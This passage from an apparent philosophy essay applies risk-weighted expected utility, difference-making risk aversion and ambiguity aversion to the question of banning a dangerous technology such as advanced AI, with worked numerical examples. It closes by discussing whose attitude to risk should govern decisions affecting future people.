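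By a similar calculation, Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund dominates his Quiet End Foundation if the 95% range for the value of the rest of the universe extends about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ units each way, roughly two thirds of the value of one long happy future. His argument for a peaceful end to humanity therefore fails for anyone who is that unsure.

Whether anyone should be that unsure depends mostly on how much life there may be elsewhere. If there may be millions of other civilizations with futures as large as ours, the background uncertainty is easily wide enough. If humanity is alone and small animals count for little, it is probably far too narrow. A person who cares only about the total value of the universe has no obvious way to keep the case for banning a technology on Earth from depending on the number of aliens, odd as that seems. Someone who cares specifically about humanity, or about the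 difference her own act makes, can leave aliens out of the decision.

The result also requires that the background be independent of how the gamble turns out, which is doubtful. If powerful technologies tend to produce lasting oppression on Earth, they probably tend to do so on other planets too. Misery here would then be more likely when the rest of the universe is also going badly. A cautious person would have more reason to avoid that misery than the calculation implies, and a much wider background might not change her mind.

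### When the future has no expected value

All of these arguments assume that the options have expected values. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that they may not. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game, whose prizes alternate between gains and losses that grow larger as they become less likely. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. We can make these terms add up to any total by changing their order, so the game has no expected value.

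The future of humanity might also have no defined expected value. Wilkinson imagines that people spread out into isolated settlements, each at least as likely to found a new one in a given period as to die out. With enough settlements, no single disaster can end them all. The average life in them might be good or bad. In this model, a future worth at least 100 times some large amount is still a tenth as likely as one worth at least that amount, so larger futures add more to the expected value. The good futures contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined.

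The model may well be wrong, but if it has any chance of being right, the overall expected value is undefined. Expected value theory then cannot rank building against banning, or any other pair of options.

One solution is to use a curved utility function that shrinks extreme values, for example by taking the fourth root of each gain and treating losses as the mirror image. People who use such a function are risk averse about great gains and risk seeking about great losses. REU in its usual form does not help. If *k* is above 2, it keeps the contribution of the good futures finite but gives even more weight to the bad ones, so every option with a chance of such a bad future is worth minus infinity. Wilkinson notes that a modified version could work, but REU's supporters would probably find the change ad hoc.

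This gives some reason to adopt a risk-sensitive rule, but one that does little to strengthen the case for a ban. In the running example, with the fourth-root function, building is worth 0.7 × 5.62 − 0.2 × 5.62, or about 2.8, and the ban is still worth 1. The break-even chance of catastrophe falls from about 60% to 49%, compared with 35% for REU at *k* = 2.

Wilkinson is uneasy about choosing an attitude to risk on these grounds, because the right attitude would then depend on how civilizations might spread through space. He proposes a way to remain risk neutral. His method matches the outcomes of two options by rank, so that the worst 1% of one is compared with the worst 1% of the other. It excludes the same small share at the top and the bottom, averages the remaining differences, and takes the limit of that average as the excluded share shrinks to zero. Under this method, adding the same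 benefit to every possible future counts as an improvement, which expected value theory could not establish.

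## Fear of making things worse, and of unknown probabilities

So far, caution has meant giving extra weight to the ways the world could turn out badly. Many people worry about a different risk, that their own efforts will achieve nothing or do harm. Philosophers call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. Someone who has it compares each option with a default, usually doing nothing, and gives extra weight to the cases in which her act helps least or makes things worse.

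In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 to give. Evie believes that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value. But the chance that her $1,000 will decide whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, while giving it to a health charity would very probably help someone. If Evie is risk neutral, giving to prevent extinction is better than saving one life for certain as long as success would save more than 10²⁴ lives. If she applies risk-weighted expected utility (REU) to the difference she makes, with *k* = 2, success would have to save more than 10⁴⁸ lives.

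Caution about the state of the world does not penalize long shots of this kind just because one donor is unlikely to change the outcome. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, Greaves expected such caution to make people more favorable to preventing extinction. By 2022, she and her colleagues thought it could make people either more or less favorable, as Pettigrew's argument suggests.

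Someone who campaigns for a ban is in much the same position as Evie, since the outcome would almost certainly be the same without their efforts. A government with the power to impose a ban is in a different position because its decision changes the outcome. Whether difference-making risk aversion favors the ban then depends on what would happen if the government did nothing.

### How the default determines the choice

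In the running example, if humanity will build the technology unless someone stops it, a ban replaces the outcome of building it with a future worth 1. If the ban is already in place, building the technology replaces that future worth 1 with the outcome of building it.

| What building would lead to | Probability | Difference made by imposing a ban | Difference made by building despite a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
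| Flourishing future | 0.7 | −999 | +999 |
| Extinction | 0.1 | +1 | −1 |
| Miserable future | 0.2 | +1,001 | −1,001 |

REU works on these differences as it does on outcomes, starting from the worst and adding each step up. At *k* = 2.5, imposing a ban scores

−999 + 1,000 × *r*(0.3) + 1,000 × *r*(0.2) = −999 + 49.3 + 17.9 ≈ −932.

Doing nothing makes no difference and scores 0, so the chooser lets humanity build. If the ban is the default, building scores

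−1,001 + 1,000 × *r*(0.8) + 1,000 × *r*(0.7) = −1,001 + 572.4 + 410.0 ≈ −18.6.

Doing nothing again scores 0, so the same chooser keeps the ban. Her values and probabilities have not changed, only the starting point.

When the ban is the default, its outcome is certain, and the score for building is its ordinary REU minus 1. Difference-making risk aversion therefore adds nothing to the case for keeping a ban, but it greatly strengthens the case against imposing one, because the worst result of a ban, depriving humanity of a flourishing future, is also the most likely. The score for imposing the ban falls as risk aversion increases, from −499 for a risk-neutral chooser to −932 at *k* = 2.5.

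If misery is still twice as likely as extinction, the break-even chance of catastrophe at *k* = 2.5 is about 29% when the ban is the default and 88% when building is. At any chance in between, the chooser keeps the default. A risk-neutral chooser breaks even at about 60% with either default. The default matters much less if extinction is the only danger. At a 30% chance of extinction, the chooser with *k* = 2.5 builds whichever option is the default.

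The default is often unclear. For a company that alone could build the technology, doing nothing means not building it, while for a government watching that company, doing nothing means letting it go ahead. If both have *k* = 2.5 and accept the probabilities in the example, the company should not start the project, but the government should not stop the company if it has already started.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, points out a similar problem with persuading other people to be careful. If a project could bring huge benefits or huge harms, persuading someone to drop it might mean losing the benefits, and the persuader would see that loss as a harm she had caused. A person who dislikes making things worse therefore has a reason not to campaign against other people's risky projects, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a cautious person.

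### The conflict with wanting a better world

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, the desire for the world to go as well as possible. In one of their examples, a fair coin determines how good the world will be. The options are as follows, using 5 for the small bonus whose size they leave unspecified.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
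| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 either way, while B improves on it by 0 or 25. At *k* = 2.5, a chance of one half has a weight of 0.177, so B's improvement is worth about 4.4, less than A's 10. A person who is risk averse about the difference she makes therefore chooses A.

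The same thing can happen with a dangerous technology. Suppose that humanity is about to build the technology in the running example, but could switch to a safer design with an 80% chance of a flourishing future and a 10% chance each of extinction and misery. Suppose also that the two designs' outcomes are independent. Switching halves the chance of misery and makes flourishing more likely, but at *k* = 2.5 it scores about −455. The new design has a 26% chance of turning out better than the old one and only a 15% chance of turning out worse, but the worse cases get about ten times as much weight. Almost any act could have unforeseen harmful effects, so St Jules worries that people with this attitude would do very little.

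Cautious choices by individuals can also lead to a worse result for the group. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Suppose the safe project saves two lives but does as much harm as one death, for a net gain of one life. The risky project is equally likely to save four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. At *k* = 2.5, the risky project is worth about 0.7 lives to each of them, so both choose the safe one. Together they achieve a net gain of two lives, though both know that they would certainly have saved four if they had both chosen the risky project.

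Rio and Renzo would avoid the problem if they were cautious about the difference they make together. But it is hard to see why the group should include only those two and not everyone. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the world as a whole.

They claim that difference-making preferences are not purely benevolent, not that such preferences are always wrong. They suggest that people who have them may want their own lives to be meaningful. That wish is understandable, but it is a weak reason for a government to accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

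### Defenses and repairs

One practical defense of difference-making risk aversion is that people usually know much more about the effects of their own acts than about the total value of the world, so concentrating on those effects may be a sensible way to do good. This is plausible for someone choosing between two health charities but less so for a ban, because nobody can work out what difference the ban makes without knowing what the technology would have led to, which is what people are unsure about.

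People may also think causing an outcome matters in itself. Most of us blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely by luck, although both took the same risk. Someone might similarly think it worse to bring about a miserable future than to miss a flourishing one. This would be a reason to treat not building as the default. But this view is about moral responsibility, and it could support a ban even for someone who is risk neutral.

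St Jules is sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion but thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences have no reason to favor a default. He proposes several ways to fix this, which he states mostly in terms of curved utility but expects to work with other accounts of risk aversion. We can apply them to the running example at *k* = 2.5.

One repair is to match the outcomes of two options by rank before measuring the differences, as Wilkinson's method does. The chooser would then accept the safer design and never choose a dominated option. But this does not help with the choice between building and banning. The ban has only one outcome, so matching changes nothing, and the chooser still sticks with whichever option is her default.

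The next two repairs treat the options more equally. The first scores each option against the other and takes the difference between the scores. The second compares both options with a random choice between them.

| Method | Score for building | Score for the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the difference both ways | 913 | −913 | Build |
| Compare with a random choice | −160 | −656 | Build |

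Both methods favor building, although ordinary REU favors the ban at the same *k*. When neither option is treated as the default, missing a flourishing future counts as a loss of 999, and a miserable future counts as a loss of 1,001. The two losses are nearly equal, but the first is three and a half times as likely. When the chooser measures the difference both ways, the ban is better only if *k* is above about 28, far beyond Buchak's limit of about 2.58.

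St Jules also suggests a curve that flattens large losses as well as large gains. This curve too favors building, whichever option is the default. So in this example, the chooser with *k* = 2.5 has a difference-making reason for the ban only if she gives the ban an initial advantage.

Some of these repairs can also make the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. With the random choice, for example, adding a temporary pause as an option can change how building compares with a ban. Many philosophers think rankings should not depend on other options in this way. St Jules is willing to accept this dependence if there is a good enough explanation for it.

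### How different kinds of caution rank causes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Laura Duffy, October 2023) compares several causes under different kinds of risk aversion. Its model estimates the value of small donations to global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. It includes a risky and a conservative type of project on existential risk. The risky type has a higher expected value than the conservative type, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy assumes that the effects last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

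The table shows some of the results, with existential-risk projects on the longer timescale. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 donated, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the donation is worse than nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Project | Risk neutral | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to bad states and strongly averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to making no difference or doing harm |
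|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project ranks first for a donor who is risk neutral or averse only to bad states of the world, and last for one who is averse to making no difference. Even a slight aversion to making no difference is enough to rule out work on existential risk. A risk-neutral person choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000 takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who requires at least 3% should not donate to any of the existential-risk projects in the model. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, the 3% requirement corresponds to a *k* of only about 1.3.

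The result changes if lowering the chance of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, even when the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. When Duffy models this separately, the conservative project keeps its score of 4 even with strong aversion to unknown probabilities. This seems the more natural way to judge a government's ban, because nobody will ever know whether the ban prevented a catastrophe, though it may be clear that it made one less likely.

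Many of the model's inputs are guesses or considered judgments, and Duffy presents the results as conditional on them. The only long-run bad outcome in the model is the loss of the future. It leaves out the possibility of a future of lasting misery, so it cannot test Pettigrew's argument that cautious people should be wary of preventing extinction.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who will win $100 for drawing a ball of a given color often prefers the first urn, whichever color it is. No estimate of the proportions in the second urn can explain this, because if the chance of drawing red is below one half, the chance of drawing black is above it.

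A common way to represent this attitude is to calculate an option's expected utility for every probability the chooser considers possible, and then average the lowest and highest results:

value = *α* × lowest expected utility + (1 − *α*) × highest expected utility.

The chooser is ambiguity averse if *α* is above 0.5. If she thinks the chance of drawing black from the second urn is between 40% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on black has an expected value between $40 and $60. With *α* = 0.75, the bet is worth $45 to her, less than the $50 that the same bet on the first urn is worth.

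Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle" for cases where regulators cannot assign precise probabilities. Under this principle, regulators would be highly precautionary about climate change but less so about nanotechnology, one of the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish.

Buchak found that an ambiguity-averse donor, unlike a risk-averse one, treats existential insurance and lottery tickets alike. Suppose each changes the probability of its outcome by somewhere between 0.005 and 0.015, rather than by exactly 0.01. Each then adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to expected utility and, with *α* = 0.75, is worth 0.75. Handing out mosquito nets still adds 1, so an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the nets and is indifferent between the other two. Those two are worth the same because expected utility gives a change in probability the same weight whether it affects the worst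 outcomes or the best. Disliking unknown probabilities therefore gives a person no special reason to worry about catastrophe.

People can also be averse to ambiguity about the state of the world or about the difference they make. Greaves and colleagues point out that the chance of human extinction is already very unclear, and that there is no particular reason to think that working to reduce it makes it less clear. Ambiguity aversion gives a reason to avoid this work only to donors who want to know the odds that their own gift will help, and that preference can also leave groups worse off. Suppose Bussaba bets on black and Rochana on red. A win saves 10 lives if the ball comes from an urn with known odds, and the equivalent of 10.5 if it comes from an urn with unknown odds. If they choose the same urn, they draw the same ball, so exactly one of them wins. With *α* = 0.75 and a 40% to 60%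 range for the chance of winning from the unknown urn, each chooses the known urn. Together they save 10 lives, when they could have been sure of saving the equivalent of 10.5.

### When the odds of both options are unknown

Suppose the chance of catastrophe from building in the running example is between 10% and 50%, with misery still twice as likely as extinction. The expected utility of building is then between 167 and 833. Even someone who considers only the lowest figure should build, because the ban is worth only 1. Ambiguity aversion alone can favor this ban only if the range extends above the risk-neutral break-even chance of about 60%. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, an *α* above 0.6 is enough to favor the ban.

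Ambiguity aversion matters more when combined with risk aversion. A person with both attitudes calculates the REU of building at each end of the range and averages the two.

| Chooser | Value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about both (*k* = 1, *α* = 0.5) | 500 | Build |
| Ambiguity averse only (*k* = 1, *α* = 0.75) | 333 | Build |
| Risk averse only (*k* = 2, *α* = 0.5) | 188 | Build |
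| Both (*k* = 2, *α* = 0.75) | −59 | Ban |

So two moderate kinds of caution can together support a ban that neither would support alone. This is because, at *k* = 2, building has an REU of about −306 if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and ambiguity aversion gives that figure three quarters of the weight.

All of this assumes that the future under the ban is certain. If its probabilities are also unknown, the chooser has to treat the ban the same way. Suppose a ban could also lead to a miserable future worth −1,000, with a probability somewhere between zero and an upper limit. For the person in the last row, building becomes the better choice again once that limit is above about 4%.

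## What can still go wrong after a ban

In the last calculation, a small chance that a ban would lead to misery was enough to make a cautious person build the technology. Almost everything before that assumed that a ban is safe. People with the same attitude to risk can disagree about a ban because they expect different things to follow.

### How a ban could go wrong

Governments might need sweeping powers to enforce a ban, and might then abuse those powers and never give them up. Some supporters of bans acknowledge this danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want the world to build the means to halt advanced AI development and then to use them, possibly for decades. They compare this plan with three others: a US government race for dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage.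 They rate the halt's risks of loss of control of AI, misuse and war as low, but rate its risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship, as "Mid".

Barnett and Scher favor the halt, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers. But their rating is a judgment with no probability attached. They also rate the risk of lock-in "Mid" under light regulation and the sabotage standoff, and "High" under the race. So they think a halt leaves much of the danger of tyranny in place, but not that it makes tyranny more likely than the alternatives do.

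A permanent ban may need more intrusive enforcement over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the same institute as Barnett and Scher's paper, warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if current trends continued. Inspectors could then no longer rely on monitoring the chips in large data centers. The treaty's restrictions on research might prevent this, but a government that polices research has more power to abuse than one that only inspects data centers.

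Someone might also develop the technology in secret. According to the draft treaty, large secret AI facilities run by states probably do not exist yet, but governments may build them once they see what is at stake, which could undermine the agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the argument by critics of a moratorium that every country might be better off if all of them stopped, but each would still gain by carrying on alone, and nobody can reliably check who is complying. But the paper's own analysis finds that stopping can be in a country's own interest, depending on countries' capacities, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is.

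Developers who break a ban will probably be less careful than those who obey it. They have already shown that they will take risks others refuse, and they cannot ask outsiders to check their work without revealing it. A ban could therefore make the technology less likely to appear but more dangerous if it does.

Finally, giving up a technology means giving up whatever protection it would have provided. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that some technologies lower the risk of catastrophe, as vaccines do for plagues. In their model, a civilization that stops advancing while it still faces a constant yearly risk of destroying itself will eventually do so. The risk from natural hazards alone is much smaller, less than 1 in 870,000 per year by one estimate they cite. This is an argument against stopping technology in general. They accept that slowing one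 dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may well reduce risk, so a narrow ban could be safe even though general stagnation would not be.

### The running example with an unsafe ban

Suppose that a ban has a 1% chance of leading to a lasting tyranny worth −50, and otherwise leads to the usual future worth 1. This tyranny is worse than extinction, but only a twentieth as bad as the miserable future that building might bring. The expected utility of the ban is

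0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49.

Its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) at *k* = 2.5 is

−50 + 51 × 0.99^2.5 = −50 + 51 × 0.9752 ≈ −0.27.

The tyranny has a probability of 1% but a weight of about 2.5%, which is enough to make the total negative.

| Option | Expected utility | REU at *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 500 | −17.6 |
| Ban with a 1% chance of tyranny | 0.49 | −0.27 |
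| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

A risk-neutral chooser ranks building first, the ban second and extinction last. The chooser with *k* = 2.5 reverses this order. She would prefer the ban to building until the chance of tyranny reached about 17%. But she would rather humanity died out than have either, which puts her in the position of Pettigrew's donor. If she supports the ban because it keeps humanity alive, her attitude to risk undermines that reason.

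Her preference for extinction depends on the low value the example assigns to the ordinary future. If the future under the ban were worth 1.3 instead of 1, she would again prefer the ban to extinction. A defender of the ban can reasonably say that ordinary human life is worth more than that, compared with a tyranny valued at −50. But the defender has to make this claim, because a low value for life without the technology is no longer only a slight problem for the ban.

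Now suppose that a failed ban leads to the miserable future worth −1,000, with probability *q*. Building is better when

−1,000 + 1,001 × (1 − *q*)^2.5 < −17.6.

Adding 1,000 to both sides and dividing by 1,001 gives (1 − *q*)^2.5 < 0.9814, so 1 − *q* < 0.9925. The ban is therefore worse than building once *q* exceeds about 0.75%.

Even a ban that reduced the chance of misery from 20% to 1% would not be good enough for this very cautious person. Building has a 70% chance of a flourishing future to set against the misery, while the ban has only a future worth 1, which makes up for almost nothing.

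The figure is so low partly because building and a perfectly safe ban are nearly tied at *k* = 2.5. At *k* = 2.58, Buchak's rough limit, the chooser would accept a ban with up to about a 1.6% chance of misery. If building had a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%, with misery still twice as likely as extinction, the chooser with *k* = 2.5 would accept a ban with up to a 22% chance of misery. So a slightly unsafe ban can still be a much better choice for a cautious person if building is dangerous enough.

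Lacking protection from other dangers matters much less here than tyranny does. If a ban leaves humanity with a chance *e* of extinction from another danger, and a future worth 1 otherwise, its REU at *k* = 2.5 is (1 − *e*)^2.5. This is never below zero, so the ban is better than building however large *e* is. The danger matters more when people have a good future to lose. In the earlier case where the future under the ban was worth 600 and building was worth 490 to someone with *k* = 2, the ban is better only if the chance of extinction under it is below about 10%.

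### If a failed ban can also turn out well

A ban that fails because someone builds the technology in secret need not end in misery. The secret project might succeed. Suppose that it would have the same chances as building openly: 70% for a flourishing future, 10% for extinction and 20% for misery. If the ban fails with probability *q*, its REU is

−1,000 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.2*q*)^2.5 + (1 − 0.3*q*)^2.5 + 999 × (0.7*q*)^2.5.

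The next table gives the chance of failure at which building openly becomes the better choice. The middle row is for a careless secret project, which has a 30% chance of a flourishing future, a 30% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of misery.

| What a failed ban leads to | The ban loses to building, at *k* = 2.5, if it fails with a chance above |
|---|---|
| Misery for certain | 0.75% |
| A careless secret project | 1.9% |
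| A secret project as safe as building openly | 3.8% |

A higher failure rate is tolerable in the last two rows because fewer of the failures end in misery. The chance that a failed ban leads to a flourishing future hardly helps. In the last row, a ban that fails 3.8% of the time has a 2.7% chance of leading to one, but a risk-averse chooser gives that chance a weight of only about 0.01%, so it adds about 0.1 to the ban's value. It would add about 27 for a risk-neutral chooser, who thinks the technology is worth building anyway and so counts the possibility of failure as an advantage of the ban.

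A very unreliable ban can be worse for the cautious chooser than no ban, because she gives so little weight to small chances of success. If the ban has a 50% chance of failing, and failure leads to the same odds as open building, the ban is worth about −158, compared with −17.6 for building openly and 1 for a ban that certainly works. The unreliable ban halves the chance of misery, but it also halves the chance of flourishing, and the weight she gives to flourishing falls by more than four fifths.

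### What insurance economics adds

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Public policy often involves self-protection too. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) gives nuclear safety and chemical regulation as examples. A ban that reduces the chance of catastrophe without eliminating it is also self-protection.

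In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not always on self-protection. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reviews the large literature that grew out of this surprising result.

Ehrlich and Becker noticed that insurance moves money from good outcomes to bad ones, while self-protection takes the same amount from every outcome and leaves the loss as large as before. If the loss happens anyway, the person has also paid to prevent it, so the worst case is worse than if they had spent nothing. That gives a very cautious person a reason not to pay.

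*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) illustrates this with a numerical example. Someone has $200 and a 65% chance of losing $100. She can pay $30 to reduce that chance to 35%. She ends up with $100 or $200 if she doesn't pay, and $70 or $170 if she does. The average is $135 in both cases, and the variance, a measure of how spread out the results are, is also the same.

A risk-neutral person is therefore indifferent. If a risk-averse person's utility is the square root of her wealth, her expected utility is 11.45 without the payment and 11.40 with it, so she keeps her money. The next table shows the same choice under REU, with each dollar worth one unit of utility.

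| *k* | REU without paying | REU after paying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 135 | Equal |
| 1.5 | 120.7 | 122.4 | Pay |
| 2 | 112.25 | 112.25 | Equal |
| 2.5 | 107.2 | 104.1 | Do not pay |

A slightly cautious person pays and a very cautious one refuses. Paying lowers the guaranteed minimum from 100 to 70, so at *k* = 2.5 it is worth 70 + 100 × 0.65^2.5, or about 104. Maximin would compare only the guaranteed minimums, 70 for paying and 100 for refusing.

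Eric Briys and Harris Schlesinger explained in 1990 why risk aversion alone does not settle such cases. Self-protection that leaves the average unchanged spreads out the worse outcomes, which risk-averse people dislike, and draws the better ones together, which they like. As Peter explains, people who especially dislike risk among the worse outcomes, a preference economists call downside risk aversion or prudence, will refuse the payment in this example if they maximize expected utility.

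The ambiguity remains when people weight outcomes by rank, as they do in REU. Courbage and colleagues report that Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas found it for rank-dependent theories in general, except that the direction of the effect is clear when the loss is very likely or very unlikely. If someone pays for a partial measure to make a loss smaller and it may not work, the worst case again combines the full loss with the wasted cost, so even self-insurance need not increase with risk aversion.

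### Removing a danger or only reducing it

McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991), in *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, suggest thinking of such spending as insurance when a good outcome is likely and as a gamble when it is unlikely. More risk-averse people spend more on the insurance and less on the gamble. The probability that divides the two cases depends on the outcomes and on how risk averse the people being compared are.

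The same pattern appears with a catastrophe that would be 1,000 units worse than the alternative. Suppose that restricting a technology makes the catastrophe less likely, but leaves people now alive worse off whether or not it happens. The table shows the largest loss to them that would be worth accepting.

| Change in the chance of catastrophe | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 0 | 100 | 190 | 232 |
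| From 20% to 10% | 100 | 170 | 196 |
| From 50% to 40% | 100 | 110 | 102 |
| From 90% to 80% | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| From 90% to 0 | 900 | 990 | 997 |

The chooser with *k* = 2.5 would pay almost twice as much as a risk-neutral one to reduce the chance from 20% to 10%. For a ten-point reduction from 50%, she would pay slightly less than someone with *k* = 2, and for one from 90%, less than a sixth of what the risk-neutral chooser would. Risk aversion is therefore a poor argument for measures that reduce the danger only a little, for people who think a technology will almost certainly end in disaster. They might still have good reason to support those measures, but only because of the size of the stakes.

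Some costs do not make the worst case worse. Peter describes a client who pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds. If the person with $200 could likewise pay the $30 only when the loss did not happen, her minimum would stay at $100. At *k* = 2.5, paying would then be worth about 124 to her, compared with 107 for not paying. Konrad and Skaperdas (1993), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection*, found that limits on how much people can lose remove some of the puzzling results in a similar way.

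Some of the harm a ban does is like the lawyer's fee, because people bear it even if the ban fails. If people live poorer or shorter lives under a ban and a secret project then destroys them, they suffer both the harm from the ban and the catastrophe. The same is true if governments build an oppressive enforcement system that fails to stop the technology. The loss of a flourishing future is different, because a ban does not deprive humanity of that future if the technology would have killed everyone. How much the insurance puzzle matters for a ban depends on how large the harms are that people bear even when the ban fails.

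Many restrictions would make a catastrophe both less likely and less severe. Peter and Zhang (2026), in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, show that risk aversion has an ambiguous effect on spending on these measures too. In their model, the effect depends on whether the probability of loss is above or below a threshold, while prudence reduces spending.

The exception is a measure that removes all risk. McGuire and colleagues show that if one person chooses a riskless option, anyone more risk averse with the same options will choose it too. REU has the same implication. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *p*, then in the table, removing the danger is worth 1,000 × (1 − *p*ᵏ), which rises with *k* for any *p* between 0 and 1. Raising *p* to a higher chance *q* that is still below 1 is worth 1,000 × (*q*ᵏ − *p*ᵏ), which can rise or fall as *k* increases. Risk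 aversion therefore reliably favors a ban that removes the risk of catastrophe and creates no new one, but it may count for or against a ban that only makes catastrophe less likely.

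## Whose attitude to risk should decide

A ban applies to everyone, however they feel about risk. In the running example, people with *k* = 2 would rather build and people with *k* = 2.5 would rather ban, and humanity cannot do both. Most of the people affected by a permanent ban are not yet born, so nobody can ask them. An official who followed her own attitude to risk would impose it on everyone affected.

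### The Risk Principle

Buchak proposes the Risk Principle for choosing on another person's behalf. Under this rule, you use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume that they are as risk averse as anyone could reasonably be. Buchak's rough limit for reasonable risk aversion is giving the worse half of outcomes five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.58. Maximin exceeds this limit because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

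The principle rests on an idea about blame. If a gamble goes badly, the person who suffers can ask why you took that risk for her. If you followed the principle, you can always answer either that she would have taken the risk herself or that no reasonable person would have refused it.

Buchak illustrates this with the driver of a carpool who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. He needs everyone's permission to drive them without repairing the belts, but he doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all of them would rather have taken the risk. By contrast, if you are buying ice cream for a friend and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, a vague memory of him once choosing vanilla is reason enough to buy it. Buchak thinks that because caution is the default for risks, while tastes have no default, we need much stronger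 evidence that someone would accept a risk before we take it for them.

Extending the argument to future people takes a few more assumptions. Buchak holds that policymakers should respond to the preferences of everyone in their charge, including people who will live in the next 200 years or so, and should give future people's interests the same or nearly the same weight as ours. We do not know how future people will feel about risk, and our own attitudes are a poor guide. Unlike voters, future people have not authorized anyone to decide for them, and we have no good reason to think that we are a representative sample of them. We must therefore treat them as very cautious. Buchak concludes that any decision whose largest effects fall on a large group of future people should be very risk-averse, as in the climate example.

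In the running example, only the most cautious reasonable people would choose the ban. But under the Risk Principle, even a risk-neutral official deciding for future people must choose as those most cautious people would. At that level of caution, building is worth about −40 and the ban is worth 1, so the official must ban the technology.

The result depends on where the limit is. If reasonable people could care at most four times as much about the worse half, the limit would be a *k* of about 2.32, and the same official would have to build. Buchak calls the figure of five "very speculative".

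### Giving extra weight to cautious people

Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more, but thinks the Risk Principle goes too far. He imagines eight climbers roped together. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch. If she falls, she will pull the others down and all of them will be badly hurt. The weather is changing, so she has to decide without asking them. She knows that they agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be. Five of them would go on and three, who are more risk averse, would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

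Pettigrew's objections to the Risk Principle concern cases where we only partly know people's attitudes to risk. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a certain risk. Under the Risk Principle, we may not take it for her. Pettigrew replies that even if she would have refused, she could disagree with our decision but could hardly blame us for following such strong evidence. He also thinks it is permissible for a government to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to oppose them.

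The principle also seems wrong to him when nobody could be harmed. If a friend and I can go on holiday to Budapest, which will be very good, or to Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, I do nothing wrong by choosing Bucharest for us both, even if my friend is cautious.

Pettigrew's alternative applies only to choices that might harm people. The chooser should combine the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight on the more cautious. One way to do this is to take a weighted average of their risk functions:

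*r*(*p*) = *λ*₁*r*₁(*p*) + *λ*₂*r*₂(*p*) + … + *λ*ₙ*r*ₙ(*p*),

where the weights *λ* add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people. If the chooser is unsure of someone's attitude, or of which people will exist, she averages over the possibilities in the same way, again leaning toward caution.

With this method, an option's value to the group is the weighted average of its values to the members. So in the running example, we can calculate how much extra weight cautious people would need for the group to favor the ban. Suppose half the population has *k* = 2.5, so building is worth −17.6 to them, and the other half is less cautious.

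| Attitude of the less cautious half | Value of building to them | How many times as much each cautious person must count for the ban to win |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 500 | 27 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 301 | 16 |
| *k* = 2 | 130 | 7 |

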